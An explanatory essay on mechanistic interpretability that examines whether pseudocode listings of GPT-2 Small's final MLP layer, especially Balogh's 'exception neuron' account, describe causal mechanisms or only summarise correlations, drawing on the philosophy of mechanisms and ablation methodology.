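# When Pseudocode Describes a Neural Network's Mechanism and When It Only Summarises Correlations

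## Networks, interventions and the GPT-2 example

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Even a small language model consists of more than a hundred million learned numbers, and reading them one by one explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for shorter descriptions, and some of them write these as programs, with if-else branches and named functions. A *pseudocode account* is a description of this kind: part of a network written out as variables, conditions and operations. The listing below condenses an account of the language model GPT-2 Small that Peter Balogh gave in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026):

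```
if exception_neuron > 0.1:
    apply_large_correction()
else:
    leave_prediction_nearly_unchanged()
```

People can agree that this listing is correct and still mean different things by it. On one reading, the neuron's value decides which line runs next, so forcing the neuron to a high value would produce the large correction. The listing then describes a *mechanism*, meaning parts of a system whose operations and causal organisation produce the behaviour. On the other reading, the listing is shorthand for a correlation in which the correction tends to be large when the neuron is active. The neuron is then a *readout*, a quantity that reliably indicates what the network is doing without controlling it. A car's fuel gauge, for example, tracks the level in the tank well, but moving the needle to "full" doesn't add petrol.

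The test after "if" is the *branch condition*. To tell whether it describes the network's mechanism or only summarises correlations, one has to know what a neuron is in a network like GPT-2 and what changes when an experimenter alters one.

### From tokens to neurons

GPT-2 Small takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Each token has a running vector of 768 numbers, called the *residual stream*. The model has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer carries information from one position to another. The MLP layer processes each position independently, according to the software company Modular's tutorial *Feed-forward network (MLP)*.

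Both kinds of layer add their output to the residual stream, so neither can directly overwrite what is there. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that an MLP layer has to output the negative of a stored entry to set it to zero. The same paper constructs a single neuron that is active exactly when certain entries have certain binary values. A transformer can therefore contain something very close to an if statement if somebody chooses the weights for that purpose, but whether ordinary training ever produces one is an empirical question.

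The MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{proj}} \cdot \text{GELU}(W_{\text{fc}} \cdot x + b) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector after a rescaling step (layer normalisation). The matrix $W_{\text{fc}}$ turns its 768 numbers into 3,072, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ turns those back into 768. In between, the function GELU multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The result is almost zero for strongly negative $z$ and almost $z$ for strongly positive $z$, with a smooth curve in between.

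A *neuron* is one of the 3,072 places in the middle, and its *activation* is the number that GELU returns there. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is the column of $W_{\text{proj}}$ that belongs to it, the formula becomes a plain sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{proj}} + \sum_{j} a_j v_j$$

Each neuron thus adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. A name such as N2123 gives only the neuron's place in the row.

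A branch condition is true or false, but activations are continuous, so researchers choose a threshold and say that a neuron *fires* when its activation exceeds it. Balogh mostly uses 0.1, which GELU reaches at an input of about 0.18. A neuron with an input of 0.17 therefore counts as silent and one with an input of 0.18 as firing, although the two add almost the same amount to the sum. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) uses 0.5 for some measurements and zero for others.

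Single neurons may also be the wrong units for a program. The concepts with which a network computes need not line up with individual neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Many researchers therefore work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features. However, Arora and colleagues find that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as those features do. This makes a neuron-by-neuron account reasonable to attempt, though it doesn't show that any particular one is correct.

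To measure how well a model predicts text, the papers use *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/32 would have a perplexity of 32, which is roughly what GPT-2 Small scores on the text Balogh used.

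### Recording and intervening

An experimenter can record activations without disturbing them by running text through the model, saving the values, and counting how often each neuron fires and which other neurons fire with it. Recording alone can establish that two things occur together across half a million tokens.

In an *intervention*, we set an internal value by hand and observe what changes downstream. The most common kind is *ablation*, which removes a component. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes the standard procedure for testing whether a chosen set of neurons has a causal effect, which is to set the activation of each neuron in the set to zero and leave all the others as they were. This removes only the chosen neurons' terms $a_j v_j$ from the sum above.

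Recording neurons and zeroing them can lead to different conclusions. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to the end of a paragraph, but only B's vector is large enough to affect the prediction. In the recordings, A fires exactly when the prediction shifts, so it would make an excellent branch condition in pseudocode, but zeroing it would not change the prediction. Such cases should be common in an MLP layer, because all of its neurons take the same vector $x$ as input and none receives another's output.

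Interventions need controls of their own. Tuomi's work on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, gives an example that involves a direction in the residual stream and not a single neuron. The average of the residual stream over a large body of text points in some direction $\hat{m}$. Tuomi rescales the part of each token's vector that lies along it:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)(x \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}$$

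Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, $\alpha = 0$ removes the component, and $\alpha = 2$ doubles it. Removing the component at layer 10 raised the share of activations above 0.5 from about 1% to nearly 10%. Subtracting the same amount along a random direction, which tests whether any disturbance of this size would make neurons fire, raised the share by only 0.15 percentage points.

Editing a network may also put it in a state that no real text would produce. Tuomi answers this worry, for this case, by giving the unedited network a bizarre input, a single token repeated over and over. The repetition shrinks the same component, and the share of positive activations at layer 24 rises from 9% to 79%.

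### Balogh's two papers

Balogh published *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* in March 2026 and a sequel, *Darkness Visible*, in April. Both are mainly about the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from zero). Both use passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with about 500,000 tokens in the main analyses.

The March paper starts from a question about curve-fitting. One common view treats an MLP layer as an approximation to some smooth function of its input. To isolate what is not linear in that function, Balogh fitted the best linear map from the layer's inputs to its outputs and kept the remainder for each token:

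$$\delta_i = y_i - (W x_i + b)$$

A small remainder means that a single matrix multiplication would have produced nearly the same output. Balogh's companion preprint *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) had already reported that such a multiplication can replace 40% of individual MLP computations in GPT-2 Medium without measurable harm. The "linear default" in the later listings comes from this finding.

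Balogh then tried to fit the remainder with polynomials of degree two to seven. On held-out tokens, they explained at most 6% of the variance at layer 9 and 26% at layer 11. Clustering the most nonlinear tokens and fitting a separate polynomial to each cluster did not work well either. Balogh takes this failure as a reason to look for discrete structure instead, but it is suggestive at best, since many smooth functions in hundreds of dimensions are not low-degree polynomials.

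To look for discrete structure, Balogh ranked tokens by the size of $\delta$, called the bottom quarter "linear" and the top 5% "highly nonlinear", and looked for neurons that fire at very different rates in the two groups. Eight neurons in layer 11 stood out. Seven of them, the *consensus neurons*, fire on most linear tokens and on few highly nonlinear ones. The eighth, N2123, is almost always silent on linear tokens and usually fires on highly nonlinear ones. It is the *exception neuron*, which Balogh calls the "exception handler".

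In Balogh's interpretation, the seven neurons are active together when the token is ordinary. The contributions of the layer's 3,072 neurons then mostly cancel, and the layer barely changes the prediction. When the seven are inactive, the exception neuron fires and the layer's output is large.

Balogh also gave the consensus neurons descriptive labels, by looking at the tokens on which they fire. The labels changed between March and April:

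| Neuron | Label in March | Label in April |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | General punctuation | Clausal continuation |
| N2361 | Subordinate clauses | Syntactic elaboration |
| N2460 | Content words | Relational embedding |
| N2928 | Default-ON | Sequential structure |
| N1831 | Default-ON | Discourse coherence |
| N1245 | Default-ON | Argument structure |
| N2600 | Default-ON | Concrete reference |

Some of these changes are refinements, but the one for N2460 is closer to a reversal. In March it was labelled the neuron for content words. The April evidence for its new label is that it fires on "an", "into", "per" and "other", most of which are function words. Balogh had warned in the first paper that the labels were after-the-fact descriptions that nobody had independently validated. Anyone who uses such a label as a variable name in a listing should include that warning.

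*Darkness Visible* extends the analysis from eight neurons to the whole layer. Balogh sorts 27 neurons into named groups, with seven consensus neurons and twenty that form a "three-tier" exception handler. In the handler, five *Core* neurons, including N2123, push the prediction toward function words such as "the". Ten *Differentiators* suppress wrong candidates, and five *Specialists* respond to structural boundaries in the text. Balogh calls the remaining 3,040 or so neurons residual neurons (unrelated to the residual stream) and describes them as entangled.

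One of Balogh's examples tracks how each group of neurons changes the prediction for "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". Before the MLP layer, the residual stream already favours "moon" because of attention. Adding the Core neurons' contribution moves the prediction toward "the". The Differentiators then lower some wrong candidates, and once the residual neurons are added, "moon" is the top prediction again. Ten of twelve prompts showed this pattern. However, the network adds all the contributions at once, and Balogh put them in order to interpret the sum.

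### The two listings

Each paper prints a listing, and the two are not versions of the same program. The March listing uses eight neurons, but these are not the seven consensus neurons plus N2123. Balogh selected them by a different comparison, between linear tokens and "barely nonlinear" ones (those between the 50th and 70th percentile of $\delta$). N2123 is absent from the list, and N2600 is the only consensus neuron on it. Paraphrased, the program runs:

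```
if N2821 fires and the other seven are silent:
    apply function-word correction
if N2821 and N2600 fire and the other six are silent:
    apply subject correction
if N2821 and N1829 fire and the other six are silent:
    apply narrative correction
else:
    use the linear default
```

Eight neurons that are each on or off can form 256 patterns, and the listing includes three. Balogh chose patterns that are much more frequent among barely nonlinear tokens than among linear ones. The first is 41 times as frequent and occurs on words like "a", "and", "is" and "the". This is evidence about the listing's conditions, but its actions have only names, which Balogh derived from the same lists of words. The listing doesn't specify what a "function-word correction" adds to the residual stream, or how it would differ from a "subject correction".

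The listing also has a bug if read strictly as code. The final "else" belongs only to the third "if", so a token that matches the first pattern would get both the function-word correction and the linear default. Balogh clearly means one chain of alternatives and labels the listing as simplified, but the error would have shown up immediately in a program meant to be run.

The April listing is the one with the 27 neurons and the exception handler. In outline:

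```
if the exception neuron fires:      # consensus has broken down
    Core (5):             shift the prediction toward function words
    Differentiators (10): suppress wrong candidates
    Specialists (5):      respond to structural boundaries
else:                               # the 7 consensus neurons agree
    leave the prediction nearly as it is
in either case:
    add the adjustments of about 3,040 residual neurons
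```

Nearly 99% of the layer's neurons are in the last two lines, outside the part that the program makes legible. The branches are less distinct than they look in the layout. The exception neuron adds a vector that points in much the same direction as the average vector of the consensus neurons (cosine similarity 0.838, where 1 would mean the same direction). Balogh writes that both paths push toward the same safe vocabulary but differ in when they are active.

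### Strong wording and disclaimers

In the March paper, Balogh's boldest language describes the relation between N2123 and the consensus neurons. The paper calls their tendency to exclude each other "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". A few paragraphs later, it describes N2123 as a monitor that detects when the consensus neurons fail to agree and "triggers the full nonlinear computation as a fallback". The April abstract presents the layer as a fully legible routing program.

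Other passages in the same papers retract much of this. At the end of its results, the March paper states that N2123 is "diagnostic, not causal", because neither zeroing it nor forcing it on for consensus tokens has a measurable effect on perplexity. Balogh compares the neuron to a display of the vote count in an election, which can be removed without changing the result. The introduction calls "binary routing" a descriptive characterisation and says it does not mean that the neurons are ideal gates. In the April paper, the caption under the 27-neuron listing says not to read it as a literal causal program, and the conclusion says that the exception neuron *indicates* which path is active.

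These statements conflict. If N2123 triggered the large correction, forcing it on should produce one, and by Balogh's own account it doesn't. So "triggers" is the wrong word, at least for this neuron on its own. "A hard IF/ELSE" can still be defended in a weaker sense. Balogh supports it by arguing that training has oriented the input weights of N2123 and of each consensus neuron so that they pick out nearly complementary regions of the input space. That may well be right, with exceptions (N2123 and N2 fire together on some 18,000 of the 500,000 tokens), but it concerns when the neurons fire and leaves open whether their firing has any effect.

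The March abstract mentions the "exception handler", a "binary routing switch" and a causal validation, but omits the finding that N2123 is only diagnostic. The causal validation is an ablation of the entire MLP layer for groups of tokens with different levels of consensus. This can show that the layer matters more for some groups than for others, but not that N2123 or any other single neuron is the cause. Someone who read only the abstract would probably think the pseudocode describes the network's mechanism.

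### Publication status and replication

Both papers are preprints, with no sign of journal or conference publication by October 2026. There is no known independent replication of the N2123 account.

Balogh looked for the pattern in two larger models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, and reports that the clean version with a single exception neuron does not replicate. The test was weak partly because Balogh checked the neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and neuron 2123 in another model is a different neuron with different weights. In Medium, he also tested layer 11, in the middle of that model's 24 layers, whereas the April paper predicts the structure only at the last layer. In Large, he tested the last layer and found a mild gradient in the wrong direction, with the neuron firing more often as more of the supposed consensus neurons fire. A proper test would repeat the search from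 scratch in each model, which Balogh leaves to future work. He also raises the possibility that limited capacity forces sharp switching on a layer with only 3,072 neurons, and that wider layers lack it.

The only later paper known to cite this work, Tuomi (September 2026), remarks in passing that the jump in firing in Phi-2 is consistent with the near-binary units that Balogh reported for GPT-2. This supports the general idea that many neurons are close to a threshold and can cross it together. It is not evidence for or against the exception neuron or the 27-neuron listing, because Tuomi's experiments cover GPT-2 Medium and several other models but not GPT-2 Small.

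## What a pseudocode listing claims, and when it describes a mechanism

In his March paper, Balogh calls the exception neuron a trigger and also compares it to a display of votes, and the same printed code would fit either description. Pseudocode has no notation for how much its author is claiming. A listing can make at least three claims of increasing strength:

- The *activation claim* summarises recordings. Certain neurons fire together, others exclude each other, and a large output tends to accompany one of the patterns.
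- The *intervention claim* predicts what will happen if an experimenter changes something specific, such as forcing a neuron on or removing a layer.
- The *mechanism claim* gives the parts that produce the behaviour, what each part does, and how the parts depend on one another.

Each can be true while the next one down is false. Two small circuits from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this easy to see. Both take four bits as input, and for all 16 possible inputs both give the output of this program:

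```
b1 = (a1 == a2)
b2 = (a3 == a4)
c  = (b1 == b2)
```

The step-by-step circuit has one part for each line of the program, and the parts are connected in the same way as the lines. In the shortcut circuit, part D1 computes whether a1 equals a2, part D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2.

Recordings of the shortcut circuit match the program on every input. D1 always equals b1, and although no single part of the circuit holds b2, an observer can recover it because b2 is true exactly when D1 and D2 agree. So the activation claim is true. But if we force D1 to the opposite value, the output stays the same, whereas in the program it would flip. D1 is therefore only a readout, and the intervention claim about it is false.

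Suppose the intervention claim covered only interventions on the four inputs. The program correctly predicts the results of all of these, so the narrower claim is true of the shortcut circuit. The mechanism claim is still false, because the circuit doesn't compute its output by comparing b1 with b2. The strength of an intervention claim therefore depends on which interventions it covers, and a claim that doesn't specify them is hard to test.

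Geiger and colleagues have a formal version of what a program claims when somebody uses it to explain a system. A causal model is a pair $(\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$, where $\mathbf{V}$ is a set of variables and $\mathcal{F}$ contains one function per variable, which computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. They count pseudocode as a computational model, alongside Turing machines and Python programs, and hold that anyone who explains something with such a model commits to some causal reading of it, if only implicitly. (Whether the network's interventions then match the program's is the subject of causal abstraction.)

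On this view, the caption under the April listing in Balogh's *Darkness Visible* is a bigger concession than it may seem. If the listing isn't a causal program, it isn't a computational explanation either, only a summary laid out as code. Some philosophers deny that computational explanation has to be causal, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. But most readers will take a listing with "if" and "triggers" as causal, so an author who means something else should say so in the listing itself.

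### What philosophers require of a mechanism

The standard for intervention claims comes largely from the philosopher James Woodward. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* summarises Woodward's view that an explanation lets us work out how a system would behave if things had been different, as well as how it does behave. Explanations meet this standard to different degrees, because one may answer many more of these what-if questions than another. A listing that correctly predicted the effect of forcing N2123 on would answer one of them. It would be a considerably better explanation if it also predicted the effect of silencing each consensus neuron, or of swapping in the attention output from another sentence.

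Answers to what-if questions can still leave out how the change comes about. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. One of their examples is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell:

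1. A spreading change in voltage repels positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped piece of protein.
2. The corkscrew rotates, which opens a pore in the membrane.
3. Another part of the protein folds into the pore and makes it selective for sodium.
4. Sodium flows in and changes the cell's voltage.

Every step in a mechanism names something that one part does to another. If we write the mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation is in the arrows, and Machamer and colleagues treat an arrow as a gap if nobody can name the activity it stands for. In the GPT-2 listing, the arrow from "exception neuron fires" to "large correction" is such a gap. The neuron may not cause the correction at all, since forcing it on has no measurable effect on perplexity.

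But in their account, mechanisms are often continuous processes that scientists divide into stages for convenience, so the smoothness of GELU doesn't by itself prevent a program with discrete steps from describing a mechanism.

Craver separates models that merely reproduce a phenomenon from models that explain it. His main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which is a hard case because the model is so good. It gives the sodium current as

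$$I_{\text{Na}} = G_{\text{Na}}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{\text{Na}})$$

where $G_{\text{Na}}$ is the maximum conductance, $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $V_{\text{Na}}$ is the voltage at which the current would be zero, and $m$ and $h$ vary with voltage and time. The term $m^3h$ invites a physical reading, as the probability that three "activation" particles are in place and no blocking particle is. Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind. They nevertheless insisted that the good fit was no evidence for it, because equations of a very different form would probably have fitted as well.

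The model predicts how currents respond to experimental interventions, so it supports a strong intervention claim. According to Craver, the model still didn't explain the impulse; researchers did so only when they worked out how protein channels open and close. Like $m$ and $h$, the variables in a pseudocode account may be useful in a formula and suggest a physical story that nobody has tested.

Two more of Craver's distinctions apply to listings. A *mechanism sketch* describes some of the parts and leaves gaps, which authors sometimes cover with *filler terms* such as "encode", "inhibit" or "process". These terms are harmless as placeholders, but they give an illusion of understanding once people forget that's what they are. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, while a *how-actually* model describes the parts that do. For example, someone might simulate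 part of the visual system in LISP without believing that the brain executes LISP's basic operations.

The components of a how-actually model have to correspond to components in the system. David Kaplan and Craver stated this in 2011 as a mapping requirement. The variables of an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables to causal relations among those components. The program above fails this requirement for the shortcut circuit because its variable b2 has no component of its own, and c doesn't depend on the component that matches b1.

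Robert Cummins's *functional analysis* is more permissive. It explains a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones, much as a program breaks a task into function calls. Craver complains that Cummins sometimes writes as if any sequence of steps from input to output would explain the phenomenon. On that view, our program would explain the shortcut circuit. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver proposed reconciling the two approaches by treating functional analyses as mechanism sketches, which become full explanations once someone fills in the parts that carry out each function.

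Not everyone accepts the requirement of correspondence. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* argues that psychological models of capacities such as object recognition can meet the standards for explanation without being mechanistic. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* defends the 1952 model, arguing that it deliberately leaves out molecular detail in order to explain how the whole cell behaves.

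I think the second defence is right about abstraction, but it doesn't help a listing like the one for GPT-2. Leaving out detail is different from including a step that the system doesn't perform. A program for an MLP layer may ignore most of the 3,072 neurons and still describe a mechanism, if the network performs the steps the program includes. Psychologists often cannot record or change the internal states their models describe. Researchers can do both to any value inside GPT-2, so they have less reason to accept the permissive standard.

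None of these standards gives a sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. The mapping requirement is still the most useful of them for pseudocode, because a reader can apply it line by line and find that only some lines pass.

### From a decodable variable to an organised mechanism

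Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, break the inference from recordings to a mechanism into smaller inferences. The paper has no new experiments, and its principles come from cases in neuroscience and machine learning where an early result seemed to show more than it did.

A system can represent information without using it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't need. So decoding a variable accurately doesn't justify a later line in the listing that reads it, as the exception neuron illustrates.

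A component's causal relevance is different from its causal role. If zeroing a component changes the output, the component matters, but the change doesn't establish what the component does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover after a permanent lesion to it. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Removing an attention head from a language model is similarly hard to interpret, because later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

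Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the operation first, then derive predictions that would not follow from a rival account, including where and when the effect appears, which downstream quantities change, and which stay roughly the same. For example, if the Core neurons push the prediction toward function words, zeroing them should lower the scores of "the" and "in" relative to other words, mainly on tokens where the exception neuron fires. A change in overall perplexity doesn't test this claim, because almost any damage to the layer could cause one.

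Knowing the correct role of every component does not settle how the components are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay, while neurons in both hemispheres of a motor area were active. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered, whereas after they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each hemisphere could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An experimenter who silenced only one hemisphere might have concluded that it was unimportant.

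This is a reason for caution about the best-known negative result on GPT-2's exception neuron. The neuron belongs to a group of five Core neurons that fire together almost all the time, so zeroing one leaves the other four in place. Zeroing all five is a more informative test. When Balogh did this, perplexity rose by 0.2% overall, but it rose by 2.4% where few consensus neurons fire and fell by 0.4% where most do. So the Core group has some effect in the cases where the listing predicts one, although the effect is small for neurons that supply 54% of the output's size on the exception path.

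The other principles in the paper concern the choices around these inferences:

- Every result depends on how researchers measured it, and a different way of corrupting the input or scoring the output can change what an intervention seems to show.
- The unit of description is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables from the population after they had excluded the individually selective neurons.
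- A good account should identify what stays the same across conditions. In some language models, the algorithm that a circuit carries out is fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out change.

If that last finding applied to GPT-2's final layer, a listing that used neuron numbers would describe a single trained network, and only a more abstract version could hold for others.

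### What descriptive pseudocode is good for

A listing that makes only the activation claim can still be worth printing, first of all as a hypothesis. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, defend models that show how something could happen, even if they don't resemble the real system. Their topic is what language models can teach us about human language, but the argument is general. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of agent on a grid and let them move if too few of their neighbours (fewer than a third, say) were of their own type. The grid ended up segregated. Schelling never showed that his "neighbourhoods" resembled real cities, but the model still undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

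Pseudocode could refute a belief in the same way. A ten-line program that reproduced an MLP layer's outputs would show that the computation doesn't need thousands of neurons, even if the network did it another way. But Schelling's model ran, and neither GPT-2 listing can, because the functions have no bodies. Machamer and colleagues remark that an algorithm that depicts a mechanism becomes a mechanism of a very different kind once it runs on a computer. If a program ran and reproduced the layer's outputs, that would show it is sufficient for the task but leave open whether the network contains it.

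The history of research on the nerve impulse suggests that naming a mechanism before there is good evidence for it can be useful. Bertil Hille, whom Craver quotes, recalled that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists at the annual biophysics meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Hille and others used the word anyway, and specifically assumed that channels were proteins, that sodium and potassium had different ones, and that gates opened and closed them. Biochemists later isolated the proteins. The word was useful because experiments could have ruled out these assumptions. "Exception handler" could be useful in the same way if it came with equally specific assumptions.

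A descriptive listing can also serve as a compact prediction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect simple empirical laws to be an important step toward a theory of neural networks, as the laws of Kepler, Snell and Planck were in physics. Snell's law is also one of Craver's examples of a formula that doesn't explain, since one can use it to calculate how glass bends light without knowing why light bends. I don't think these two views conflict, because a lens maker can use the calculation without the explanation.

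A compact prediction still has to be accurate, and its accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Balogh trained a three-level decision tree to predict from on/off neuron values whether a token needs the nonlinear part of the MLP. The tree was right for 80.7% of held-out tokens, against a baseline of 74.7%. The improvement is real but fairly small, and readers of a listing that reported both numbers could judge how well its branches predict.

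Balogh also suggests skipping the last MLP layer for tokens on which all seven consensus neurons fire. This relies on the intervention claim that removing the layer from those tokens does no harm, but doesn't require the consensus neurons to control anything. His results on that claim conflict. In the April paper, the layer lowers the average probability of the correct next token when all seven neurons fire. In the March paper, removing it from such tokens raises perplexity by 10.1%. He leaves measuring how much skipping would hurt performance overall to future work.

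### Reading a listing construct by construct

The table shows what an author commits to by presenting a pseudocode listing as a description of a mechanism. An author who wants to claim less can state which rows to ignore.

| Construct | What it commits the author to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Some identifiable part or pattern of activity carries this value, and the lines that mention the variable depend on it | Nothing in the network carries the value, or changing it has no effect on those lines |
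| Condition | The test, with its threshold, sorts inputs in the way the listing describes | Many inputs fall on the wrong side, or a reasonable change of threshold moves a large share of them |
| `if` | Changing the condition's value changes which operation follows | An experimenter forces the value and the same operation follows |
| `else` | When the condition is false, the first operation stops and the alternative takes place | The first operation continues at much the same strength |
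| Function call | The named parts turn a stated input into a stated output | The output differs from what the name promises |
| Order of lines | Later lines use the results of earlier ones | Changing an earlier result leaves the later ones as they were |
| Omitted remainder | The parts left out don't account for the behaviour and don't alter the listed steps | Removing the listed parts changes little, while removing the others changes a lot |
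| Range of inputs | The listing holds for every input of the stated kind, in the stated model | It fails on inputs within that range |

Balogh's April listing has trouble with most of these rows. Its first line counts the consensus neurons that fire and stores the number in `consensus`. The "if" tests N2123 instead, and consensus appears again only in a comment, so deleting the variable would not change what the program does. The count is presumably there because Balogh considers consensus the real condition and N2123 its indicator, in which case the "if" should test `consensus`.

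N2123 also appears both in the condition and among the Core neurons inside the branch. Zeroing it makes the condition false and removes part of the operation, and the listing gives no way to tell these effects apart.

The condition reads `N2123.fires`, with no threshold. By Balogh's figures, the neuron's activation exceeds 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens and 1.0 on 11.3%. The listing can only describe an exception handler if the threshold is the higher one, because at 0.1 the "exception" would occur on most tokens.

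In a program, the functions inside the "if" branch run only when the condition is true. N611, one of the Differentiators, is active on 71.8% of the tokens on which N2123 fires and on 67.2% of tokens overall, so its firing hardly depends on the branch. The "else" branch contains only comments. According to two of them, the MLP's contribution is counterproductive there and the architecture has no way to bypass it, which implies that no separate path exists.

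We can tell without an experiment that the order of the lines doesn't describe a sequence of steps in the network, because all the named neurons are in one layer and work in parallel. Order would be meaningful in a listing that covered several layers.

The remainder consists of about 3,040 neurons and appears, from the available measurements, to account for much of the layer's effect on perplexity. When Balogh zeroed all twenty handler neurons, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Removing the entire layer raised it by 16.9% in his March measurements. The comparison is rough because the runs used different numbers of tokens and the effects of separate ablations needn't add up. But the gap is large, and readers of the listing will naturally assume that the named functions are the important ones.

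Machamer and colleagues distinguish how abstract a description is from how widely it applies. "DNA is copied into RNA, which specifies protein" covers nearly all life on Earth, while the equally abstract "RNA specifies protein" covers only some viruses. The GPT-2 listing rests on one model and one collection of encyclopedia articles, although, like other pseudocode, it looks general because it is abstract. Balogh warns that the consensus labels may not hold for dialogue, code, poetry or legal text.

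Balogh also tested the limits of the handler with 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". "The vet" can be the object of "scratched" but not of "struggled", so "took" should be more surprising after "scratched". N2123 responded almost identically to both versions (0.102 and 0.105 on average), and Balogh concludes that the handler reacts to uncertainty about vocabulary, not sentence structure.

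This conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the "scratched" sentence was more surprising to GPT-2 in 10 of 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits, but the individual values it prints give 8 of 15 and a median of 0.3 bits. If GPT-2 barely distinguished the two versions, we wouldn't expect the neuron to distinguish them either.

### Function names

Function calls need separate treatment because a name can persuade readers before they see any evidence. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for calling a data structure "GOAL" or the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He wrote, in a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott's remedy was to call the loop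 "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

The remedy works on the April listing too:

```
if N2123 > t:
    G1(5 neurons)
    G2(10 neurons)
    G3(5 neurons)
G4(about 3,040 neurons)
```

Only a grouping of neurons is left. Justifying the name "suppress wrong candidates" would require a description of G2's inputs and outputs. That description can't use the word "wrong" as it stands, because the layer receives information about the text so far, and which candidates are wrong depends on the next token, which only the researcher knows. At most, G2 lowers the scores of certain tokens in certain contexts, and these tokens usually turn out to be wrong. The description would have to specify those tokens and contexts.

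"Suppress" has a problem of its own. GPT-2 turns the score $s_t$ of each token into a probability by comparing it with all the others:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

Adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so lowering all the wrong candidates by 1 gives the same probabilities as raising the correct one by 1. Balogh found that zeroing the ten Differentiators raises perplexity by 1.3%, which is good evidence that they help. But perplexity depends only on the probabilities, so this result can't distinguish suppression of wrong candidates from promotion of the right one. To support the name "Differentiators", one would have to show that the ten neurons lower the scores of particular competitors while leaving most other tokens' scores roughly unchanged.

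Other names in the listing are also too strong. "Reset vocab" implies that the Core neurons clear the existing prediction and start again, but an MLP layer can only add to the residual stream. "Repair subword fragments" implies that something was broken, when the neurons may only be raising the scores of tokens that continue an unfinished word. "Raise the scores of word continuations" would be a plainer name, and an experiment could check it.

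Balogh makes much the same objection to the term "knowledge neurons", which Damai Dai and colleagues used in 2022 for neurons that seemed to store particular facts in the language model BERT. Balogh applied their method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which is odd if each neuron stores a specific fact. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt made the correct answer more likely for 17 prompts, and raised its probability by an average of 8 percentage points across all 20. He concludes that in this layer they are "routing" neurons. His evidence against the old name is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish the new one. The zeroing experiment shows that these neurons make the correct answer less likely, and a neuron can do that without routing anything.

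## What "if" can mean in a network that runs every neuron

A computer running an ordinary program skips the branches it doesn't take. But for every token, GPT-2 computes all 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and multiplies all their activations by the output matrix. Balogh points out that the "fast path" in his March paper, which tokens take when the consensus neurons agree, is no faster because the hardware does the same work either way.

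An "if" in pseudocode for GPT-2 can't mean that a branch is skipped, as it does in Python, because GPT-2 runs every neuron. The "if" can still be accurate in weaker senses, and some other architectures do skip some computation.

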